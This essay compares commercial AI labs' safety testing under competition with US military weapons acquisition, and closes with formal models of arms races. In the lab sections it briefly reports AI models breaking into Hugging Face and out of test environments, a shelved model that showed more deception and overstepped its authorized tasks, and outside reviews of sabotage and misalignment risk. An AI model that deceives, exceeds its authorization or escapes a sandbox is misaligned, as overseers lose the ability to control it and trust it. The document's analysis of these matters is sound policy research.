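# Does Commercial AI Competition Predict Military AI Safety Behavior?

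## The question and how defense buying differs from a market

In a race to the bottom on safety, competitors cut back on tests and safeguards because each fears that a rival will get ahead. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have shortened safety tests and loosened public commitments while racing one another. Armed forces compete over AI too, and many writers infer that this competition will affect weapons in the same way. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) suggested that a rush to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots, and that a similar rush could lead militaries to put AI systems into service before testing them fully.

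The inference from commercial to military AI is plausible, but the evidence comes from companies that sell software, and the conclusion is about governments that buy weapons. "Transfer" here means using evidence from one setting to support a claim about another. "Safety behavior" means what an organization observably does about risk: how long and how widely it tests, who does the testing, whether it fixes faults before release, whether it delays release, and whether it monitors and discloses afterwards. Statements of principle don't count, since militaries and AI companies both publish many of them.

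People who make this inference may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is only about direction: safety behavior gets worse when military rivalry intensifies, as it does among companies. An armed force that tested for longer, or held a system back, as a rival drew closer would be evidence against this claim. A single careful program would not be, because it might have been careful anyway, so the evidence has to show behavior changing after the pressure changes.

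A stronger version of the claim adds that the effect is similar in size. Testing it requires using the same measure for both, such as the share of planned tests an organization skipped or the number of known faults it left unfixed at release. If companies under pressure skipped half their planned tests and weapons programs skipped a twentieth, the effect would be in the same direction for both, but the stronger claim would be false.

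In the boldest version of the claim, both sectors also cut tests for the same reasons. Companies cut tests because customers and investors may go to whoever releases first. If weapons programs skip tests mainly because their funding runs out in September, or because troops under fire need something within days, then the two sectors look alike for unrelated reasons, and remedies for one will not work in the other. For example, an agreement between rivals to slow down together would help where fear of the rival drives the cuts, but not where a budget deadline does.

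### From requirement to fielding

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the buyer is the Defense Department (also called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, the Department of War). A purchase begins with a requirement, which states what the forces need. For a drone that picks out vehicles in video, the requirement might set its range, the weather it must fly in and how often it must correctly tell a tank from a truck. A military team called a program office then manages the purchase of that one system, and its superiors judge it on cost and schedule.

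The program office hires a contractor to build the system to a written specification. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a US National Academies study of how the Pentagon gets its software, reports that a fixed-price contract gives the buyer a strong motive to avoid changes, even after learning something new. A contract that reimburses the supplier's costs is easier to change but leaves the government with more of the financial risk.

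The system then goes through two rounds of testing. In developmental testing, the developer and the program office check whether it meets its specification. In operational testing, typical users try it in realistic conditions to see whether it would work in combat. The drone might pass developmental testing by recognizing tanks in clear desert footage, then fail operational testing when a tired corporal flies it in the rain against tanks covered with branches. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983, judges the operational tests independently of the program offices. It also oversees live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a system to see what it survives. Fielding comes last, when the system goes to operating forces, much as a company releases a product.

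In practice, phases overlap, and officials can grant waivers that let programs skip required tests or reviews. In its defense law for fiscal 2016, Congress also created a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for delivering working prototypes without all the usual steps.

### Five differences from a consumer product

A company that releases a chatbot chooses most of its own tests and decides when they are finished. A major weapons program must be tested by people it did not hire, who do not lose money or promotions if the schedule slips. This should lead to more caution, but only in the programs that independent testers examine.

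A weapon also has a single buyer, whereas a consumer product has many customers who can leave. The National Academies found that competitive pressure on the supplier ends once the government has awarded the contract. Committee members from commercial industry said reliability and security were among executives' top worries, because failures reduce sales. Those from the defense industry said security flaws would make no perceptible difference to a contractor's market position. The committee admits that hard data are scarce, so its account rests on practitioners' testimony. Still, it complicates the inference from commercial to military behavior, because in this account competition makes commercial products *more* dependable and the lack of it makes defense products less so. Companies probably lose sales over faults that customers notice, but not necessarily over faults that harm other people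 or appear years later, and many of the worries about frontier models concern these less visible faults.

Unlike scattered customers, a single buyer can write safety requirements into the contract and refuse delivery if they aren't met. But it can also waive those requirements, and enforcing them is harder when there are few other suppliers. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, issued in November 2025, reports five major prime contractors, down from 51 after the Cold War.

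Failure also has different consequences for a defense supplier than for a commercial one. A cloud-computing company that breaks its promises on uptime owes its customers penalties. A defense contractor often gets paid extra to fix vulnerabilities in what it delivered, which the National Academies say encourages minimally compliant systems, and US law shields suppliers from some suits over designs that the government approved. The program manager may not answer for the result either, because officers rotate between posts and the one who started a program has usually moved on several times before it delivers. When a weapon goes wrong, it harms the troops who use it and whoever is nearby. The military has a reason for care that a chatbot company lacks, because some of these people are its own, but others are foreign civilians who have no say in the purchase.

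Faults are also harder to see. Millions of people use a popular AI model, and they post its mistakes within hours. Few people use a new weapon, fewer are allowed to talk about it, and in peacetime nobody uses it against a real enemy. The National Academies describe developers who, because of secrecy, cannot test on real-world data or on the complete system. These developers hand their part to another organization, which returns results without the details of any failure. Governments see little of one another's testing. A company can try out its competitor's product, but a defense ministry has to guess how far along the other side is, and may overestimate it.

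War adds a fifth difference, urgency. A company that delays a product loses revenue, but delaying a weapon in wartime can kill soldiers who would have been safer with an imperfect system than with none, so skipping a test can be the humane choice. War also provides feedback that is missing in peacetime, because combat quickly exposes weapons that do not work. Whether urgency makes safety behavior worse therefore depends on whether anyone stops to fix the problems found in combat.

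### Why defense might be more careful, or less

People who expect defense to be more careful than the market point first to commanders' strong reasons to insist on control. A weapon that misidentifies targets or ignores an order to stop may kill the commander's own troops or widen a war. Military specifications also demand equipment that survives heat, shock and rough handling, and Scharre notes that buyers accept extra size and weight, or worse usability, to get it. Federal law requires operational and live-fire tests of major weapons, and a yearly report on that testing, such as DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The bureaucracy is also slow, so many officials have a chance to object to a system that takes a decade to arrive.

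These habits may not fully extend to AI. A computer that can survive a fall from a truck may still run a model that mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes testing as already embedded in the department's culture, but complains in the same passage that the department has no standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

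Those who take the opposite view expect defense to be more reckless. Armed forces tolerate accidents that would ruin an airline. Secrecy hides faults from outsiders who might complain, and suppliers have little to fear from the courts. Most importantly, a state may believe that losing a race to a rival means losing a war, rather than just sales, so it may accept a one-in-twenty chance of a bad accident to avoid falling behind.

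That last argument overlooks that fear of a rival is also a reason to test, because a weapon that doesn't work gives no advantage. The two camps disagree only about faults that leave combat performance intact, such as a rare malfunction, a danger to bystanders, or a tendency to escalate a crisis. A buyer will worry about a drone that cannot find tanks whatever the rival is doing, but a buyer in enough of a hurry may not worry about one that finds tanks very well and occasionally targets an ambulance. Cases in which testers caught the first kind of fault are therefore weak evidence about the second.

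### Scharre's argument

Scharre, then a vice president at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote the fullest short statement of the worry. He takes it seriously, despite his paper's title, but objects to the phrase "arms race." He borrows a definition from Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and that in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent. By one estimate the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, which is far from an arms race. Scharre prefers "security dilemma," in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. He worries that this dilemma may speed up combat until people can no longer control it, and that it may lead militaries to rush AI into service.

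He first argues that haste is dangerous because machine learning brings new ways to fail and methods for testing it had not caught up. He quotes a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications." He accepts the cautious camp's main point, that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust systems, and thinks that without competition they might manage the problem more or less satisfactorily.

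But they also tolerate accidents. Scharre writes that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents of all kinds accounted for nearly 32 percent of deaths in the forces. Even in Iraq and Afghanistan, accidents caused 19 percent and 16 percent of US deaths, respectively. He calls this "business as usual." An institution with that attitude may accept still more risk when it is worried about a competitor, perhaps without knowing it, because nobody has accident rates for a technology still in development and organizations under pressure can become too optimistic about the odds. Scharre cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example.

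He then answers the objection that armed forces are too slow to rush anything. Buying a weapon has many stages, and an organization can move slowly through one and rush another. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, which the Pentagon's acquisition chief later called "acquisition malpractice." A sluggish bureaucracy is therefore "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding." This is the best part of the article, because a single well-documented program is enough to show that slowness is not a safeguard in itself.

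The death figures are weaker evidence because they include off-duty crashes, which have no bearing on how the Navy tests missiles. The figures match his source, the Congressional Research Service's *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths Since 2006* (2021), which lists 5,419 accidental deaths outside war operations and 5,913 in all. According to the research service's update, *Trends in Active-Duty Military Deaths From 2006 Through 2021* (2022), 39 percent of accidental deaths involved vehicles, and alcohol or drugs played a part in 14 percent. More recent figures separate off-duty crashes from other accidents. In fiscal 2025, these crashes caused 46 of the Navy's 61 accidental deaths and 28 of the Marine Corps's 40, according to *US Navy reported 61 accidental deaths in fiscal 2025* (Ceder, 2026).

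Accident trends do not settle the matter either. Accidental deaths fell from 1,556 in 1980 to 225 in 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many people have died in the US military, and how?*, but these are counts, not rates, and the force was larger in 1980. The Army lost 20 soldiers to on-duty accidents in fiscal 2021, the lowest figure on record according to Army Times' *On-duty fatal accidents plummet across Army, but off-duty ones rise* (2021). But Toropin and Kessler (2025), in *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024*, found that the rate of the most severe aircraft accidents per flight hour rose 55 percent between fiscal 2020 and 2024. A former military pilot they interviewed blamed heavier operational demands and flying time lost during the pandemic. None of these series measures how much danger the Pentagon accepts when it fields something new, which is the measure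 Scharre needs.

Program histories come closer. Scharre's show that military programs under pressure skip tests, but they are weaker evidence that competition with another state causes the pressure. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft that crashed four times during development. Its program manager blamed a rush to meet a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft. Scharre presents the link to competition between states as a forecast, using "may" and "could" throughout.

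He therefore wants states to invest in testing, be open about how they test so that rivals feel less need to hurry, agree on codes of conduct where they can, and stop talking about an AI arms race.

### What has changed since 2021

When Scharre wrote, the Pentagon was adding safeguards, and he praised a May 2021 memorandum on "Responsible AI" that called for a new testing framework. Policy has since shifted toward speed. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that the department would take more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to troops in combat. The Department of War strategy of the same month includes a section titled "Reduce Test Oversight" and eliminates JCIDS, the Pentagon-wide process for reviewing requirements. It also proposes cash awards for program managers who take risks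 that turn out well. It would be hard to tell whether a manager who won an award had shown good judgment or had skipped a test and been lucky.

The independent testers have lost the most. Hegseth ordered DOT&E in May 2025 to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and the office had 45 that September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programs on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, in part because some had finished testing or ended. Only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle-tier route were on the list in February 2026. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reports that staff said the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The auditors found a higher risk of undetected faults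 but did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, so outsiders will now find such a case harder to spot.

In answer to its critics, the department says in its strategy that speed must not compromise technical excellence. It calls for fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more people who conduct tests, and it returns most oversight to the services. If the services test as rigorously as before, little may change. But they would be overseeing tests of their own programs, and Congress set up DOT&E so that someone outside the services would check those tests.

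Two other developments bear on his argument. The first is a jump in overall defense spending. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends about $1.07 trillion, which it calls the largest annual sum in US history in real terms. Compared with the roughly $700 billion Scharre gave for 2020, that is growth of about 6 percent a year before inflation, still below Wallace's line. But the committee complains that several budgets in between lagged inflation, so much of the rise is recent. The second development is the use of commercial AI in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. When the military uses a commercial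 model, any effect of commercial pressure on that model's testing carries over directly, whether or not armies behave like markets.

Rivalry is part of the official reasoning for these changes, as a race to the bottom would predict. The strategy's first stated aim is to field technology faster than adversaries do. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September 2026 was meant to make up for an acquisition system that lags behind technology. The order that cut DOT&E, however, cited efficiency and a promised $300 million a year in savings. Competition with China was also already years old in 2025, when the new administration took office. The change therefore fits the claim that military safety behavior can move in the same direction as the companies', but whether competition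 caused it remains in doubt.

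## How commercial AI labs test under competition

### Testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests of new models from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people, all OpenAI employees or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but only days for o3, a 2025 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless".

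The testers also complained that testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check how far someone could push a model toward harmful uses, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Testers do this partly by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on specialized data. The Financial Times found that the company had run such tests only on older, less capable models. Some tests used "checkpoints," versions of a model that the developers were still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, presumably because the version released to the public then goes untested.

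OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The following week it published a new version of its rules for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which gives more of the reasoning. New methods let the company improve a model with less training, so it releases models more often and wants tests that can keep up. Every major model goes through automated tests. OpenAI runs slower "deep dives," such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behavior, when an internal Safety Advisory Group requests them. A model derived from one that OpenAI has already judged below the danger threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures.

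This is a reasonable defense of short tests for small updates, but o3 was not a small update. In the same document, OpenAI cites the step from o1, its predecessor, to o3 as an example of a "generational model improvement." Automation may cut the time for a fixed set of questions from a month to an afternoon, but it doesn't explain why human testers, who work no faster than they did in 2023, got only days. It also doesn't explain why the fine-tuning tests lapsed. OpenAI's answer was that no standard requires them.

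Automation and rivalry can also both be part of the explanation. A company that releases models more often needs faster tests, and it may be releasing more often because its rivals do.

Fifteen months later, outside testers were still short of time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testing groups often share one connection to a model, with capped usage, so they cannot run large evaluations before the release date. Their tests have also become more expensive. One evaluation company that wanted to test whether models could exploit undisclosed software flaws would have had to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

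Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier models, gave Axios a different explanation for the short testing windows. He said companies let outsiders in voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." On this account, the windows are short because testers can't insist on longer ones. That could happen without competition, although competition would make a company more inclined to limit testing time. The law gives the Pentagon's operational testers a stronger position on major programs.

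### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its commitments more openly. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in the version issued on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

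Anthropic's main reason for loosening its promise to pause is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to add protections while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore loosened the promise before it ever had to pause, rather than after a rival overtook it during a pause.

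In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons, only one of which is closely related to competition. First, the company had found its capability thresholds ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, federal politics had turned toward competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, some of the protections planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft by governments "currently not possible." A company with no rivals would still face the first problem and much of the third.

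An executive was blunter, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor. Together with the policy text, this is good evidence that competition affected the decision, because companies rarely put such a motive in writing. But it may not be the only motive, since a company looks better saying that its rivals would be worse than saying that pausing would be expensive.

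The new policy is stricter in some ways. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its protections against them, to set public safety goals, and to grade itself on those goals. Anthropic also says it will keep or improve the safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that it switched on in May 2025. In February, the company changed a promise about its future behavior. For the comparison with armed forces, that matters less than a skipped test would, but more than a change to a statement of principle, because employees and outsiders could have held the company to the promise.

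### Policies that depend on what rivals do

At least two leading companies have safety rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

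The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, but the least careful company still determines how far the others can lower their protections. If two of three companies have this clause and the third releases a dangerous model with weak protections, the other two may lower theirs to just above the third's level, provided each decides that overall risk would not rise much. The clause does stop those two from undercutting each other.

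OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a planned release is safe enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. None of the four conditions applies to that comparison, so a rival's carelessness might lead OpenAI to accept slightly more risk without announcing it.

Anthropic's policy covers competitors in an appendix. The company promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes no such promise when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation that people who fear a race to the bottom have in mind. If the company decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models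 are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve the risk report. The appendix was still in the July 2026 version of the policy.

These clauses show that the companies expect competition to affect their safety behavior and have planned for it, but not that either has yet relaxed a safeguard because of a rival. OpenAI would have to disclose publicly any use of its main clause, so outsiders should at least learn if it uses that one.

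### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI, which cut its testing times in 2025, slowed its research in the summer of 2026. In July its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" hacking abilities, the level at which its framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. It expanded its tests, stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

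OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave details eleven days later. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring systems inspected what models did with their tools, and by the company's estimate they used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they monitored. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research." These figures are OpenAI's own, but they describe expensive changes in behavior. A count of testing days before release would not capture those changes, because they happened during training.

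The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about five weeks after the warning. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

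OpenAI's decision to shelve a nearly finished model in a crowded market is hard to explain as a simple race to the bottom. But a model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, and customers would soon have noticed. The decision is therefore similar to a military tester rejecting a drone that cannot find tanks, and is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a fault that only harmed outsiders. The August slowdown is better evidence on that point, because many customers would want a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and most of the danger falls on other people.

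OpenAI has since described its precautions more fully. On the day it confirmed the shelving, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could check the 35-second limit, but the post is the company's own account and doesn't settle whether outside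 testers now get more time.

### Who rewards caution?

Pressure from employees and the public probably contributed to the change. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about a voluntary pause that rival labs would join. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that this followed resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of test environments. Siddiqui also reports that so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A delay of some weeks had evidently not driven customers away, so caution may hurt companies less than they fear. But a company that cannot serve its existing customers also gives up less by holding back its next model.

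Regulation and the prospect of lawsuits have also given companies reason to be careful. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026). Such laws mostly require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This makes it harder to abandon a practice quietly, but the laws don't specify how long a test must last.

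Competition can sometimes raise standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that it had hoped for this "race to the top" from the start. It also says its policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse than it otherwise would have. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, and an executive called the release "deliberately more conservative." But it is hard to find a customer who chose a model because its maker had tested it for longer. The rewards in these cases came mainly from staff, governments and the public, who respond more to accidents and scandals than to an extra month of testing.

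### What outside reviewers could establish

Companies wrote most of this record themselves, so independent checks are valuable. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models and has seen material that the public has not. Its March 2026 review, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, drew partly on measurements of the model's abilities that METR had made for other purposes. Its May 2026 review examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim may still have been true.

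In October 2026, METR published another review, this time of a later Anthropic report's coverage of misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

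Outside reviewers could judge whether an argument held up and whether the public version was too optimistic. They could not rule out a danger that nobody had found, and METR said it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also could not tell why the evidence was thin, because the report would look much the same whether the company was rushing to beat a rival or nobody yet knew how to make a strong case.

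Anthropic chooses its reviewers, and its February policy requires a full outside review only when a model could greatly speed up research and the public report leaves out important information. None of its models had that ability when it adopted the policy. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company and are free to publish criticism. METR has been blunt, which suggests that depending on Anthropic for access has not kept it from criticizing the company. Still, METR can only criticize a release, while a military buyer can refuse to pay after a bad test report.

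### Was competition the cause?

The evidence about motive is uneven. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI cut safety testing in 2025 because it wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That is direct testimony, but it is anonymous, and a tester with a short deadline may not know why an executive set it. Other accounts of the same report are vaguer. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com article, says the cuts come "as OpenAI races to release updated AI models," which gives the timing but not the cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies were "all in a rush," but they could be rushing for reasons other than competition, such as impatient investors.

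The best testimony that competition influenced a lab concerns Anthropic's policy change, because the company named competition in its own document. The testimony is weakest for the short testing windows given to outside testers in July 2026. Axios mentions them alongside the race to market, but Chan, the only person in the article who explains them, attributes them to access being voluntary.

This record contains no experiment in which researchers raised competitive pressure and held everything else constant. The closest evidence is OpenAI's history. OpenAI still had rivals between April 2025 and September 2026, yet it became more careful in several ways that required sacrifices after a serious incident and a worrying test result. Competition alone therefore does not determine how a lab behaves, though it may still have made OpenAI less careful than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI says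 that its pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

The commercial record moderately supports the claim about direction. One company shortened its tests and another withdrew a promise, and in both cases people involved named competition as a reason. The later tightening shows that an accident can reverse the trend, at least for a while.

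This evidence gives almost no support to any claim about how much companies cut testing. Going from six months to a week is a cut of about 96 percent, but calendar time is a poor measure when machines do part of the work, and the comparison uses one of the longest test periods and one of the shortest. None of these accounts gives the share of planned tests that a company skipped or the number of known faults in a model at release. They therefore provide no commercial figure to support a forecast that armed forces will cut their tests by as much as AI companies did.

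The companies' proposals suggest that competition may limit how long labs test. OpenAI now wants labs to agree on thresholds that none of them would cross without showing that its safeguards work, and Anthropic wants outside bodies to hold every frontier developer to the same standard. Companies might propose such rules because fear of rivals keeps them from testing longer, but a company that has already slowed down might also propose them to make its competitors do the same. If competition is the main cause, labs should test for longer once such rules bind all of them, but OpenAI's proposal still leaves open where the thresholds would lie and how a lab would pass.

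## Race models and a race experiment

With a formal model, unlike with the commercial record, researchers can vary competition while holding everything else constant. They specify what each competitor wants and knows, then work out how much safety each would choose as competition changes. The results depend on the assumptions, but they help identify which features military rivalry would have to share with commercial rivalry for the two to produce similar behavior.

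### Two states and one dangerous weapon

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a powerful new military technology, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state i starts with a research capability x_i, which reflects factors such as its wealth and military spending. It then chooses a safety level s_i between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k_i = x_i − s_i. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would hurt both states equally.

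Better performance makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. State i wins with probability

P_i = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever the states do. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning when m is 4, and 73 percent when m is 10.

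The other key quantity is enmity, η, which measures how much worse off a state is when its rival wins safely than when it wins itself. A state's own safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − η. At η = 1, a state regards its rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Its expected payoff is

u_i = s_i·P_i + (1 − η)·s_j·P_j

Suppose the two states are equally capable and both know it. Each wins half the time, so a small increase in safety is worth half that amount to a state, through wins that go well. But it also lowers the chance of winning, by m/4 per unit of safety when the odds are even. Each win that passes to the rival costs the state ηs, the difference between a safe win of its own (worth s) and one by the rival (worth (1 − η)s). At the best choice the gain equals the loss:

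1/2 = (m/4)·η·s, which gives s* = min{1, 2/(mη)}

The formula takes a minimum because safety cannot exceed 1. When decisiveness m is 4 and enmity η is 0.5, s* is 1 and nobody cuts corners. Doubling enmity to 1 halves safety to 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If decisiveness then rises to 10, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Both states would prefer full safety to that last outcome, because it would raise each one's expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.5. But if one state then cut its safety to 0.8 while the other stayed at 1, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 88 percent and its payoff would rise to 0.70. The other state would then have a reason to cut too, and this race to the bottom would return both to a safety level of 0.2, even though neither is careless or misinformed.

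Under the formula, both states choose full safety whenever mη is 2 or less, so a modest increase in enmity may change nothing. The same increase from a higher starting point could be very dangerous. A study of mildly hostile armed forces might therefore find that competition has no effect on testing and still be a poor guide to how they would behave in a worse rivalry.

In the model so far, only the winner's shortcuts matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser tests or uses the technology too, as usually happens with weapons. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and chooses less of it. If both sides' shortcuts matter equally, the safety level in the example with m = 4 and η = 1 is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

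### What rivals know about each other

Equal rivals who know they are equal are a special case. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations, in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both. Knowing neither is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because a state that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

Whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is safer depends on decisiveness. Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less, or more dangerous, because states that find they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and private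 knowledge is safer above that. They illustrate the pattern with historical cases, including the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, but one case for each combination of secrecy and closeness is too few to test it.

Openness looks worse in the earlier model that Emery-Xu and colleagues generalize. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, which amounts to infinite decisiveness. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. A lead of 0.3 with enmity of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a tie gives 0. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally increases the danger, though they found that public knowledge could be safer than private knowledge when enmity was low. Openness looks better when luck also affects who wins,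 as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Armstrong and colleagues also model races with more than two teams. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where e is enmity and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With e and μ both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. More teams also raise the chance of disaster when capabilities are public. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, more teams can lower it. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

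A newer model of companies supports the simpler intuition that more competition reduces safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

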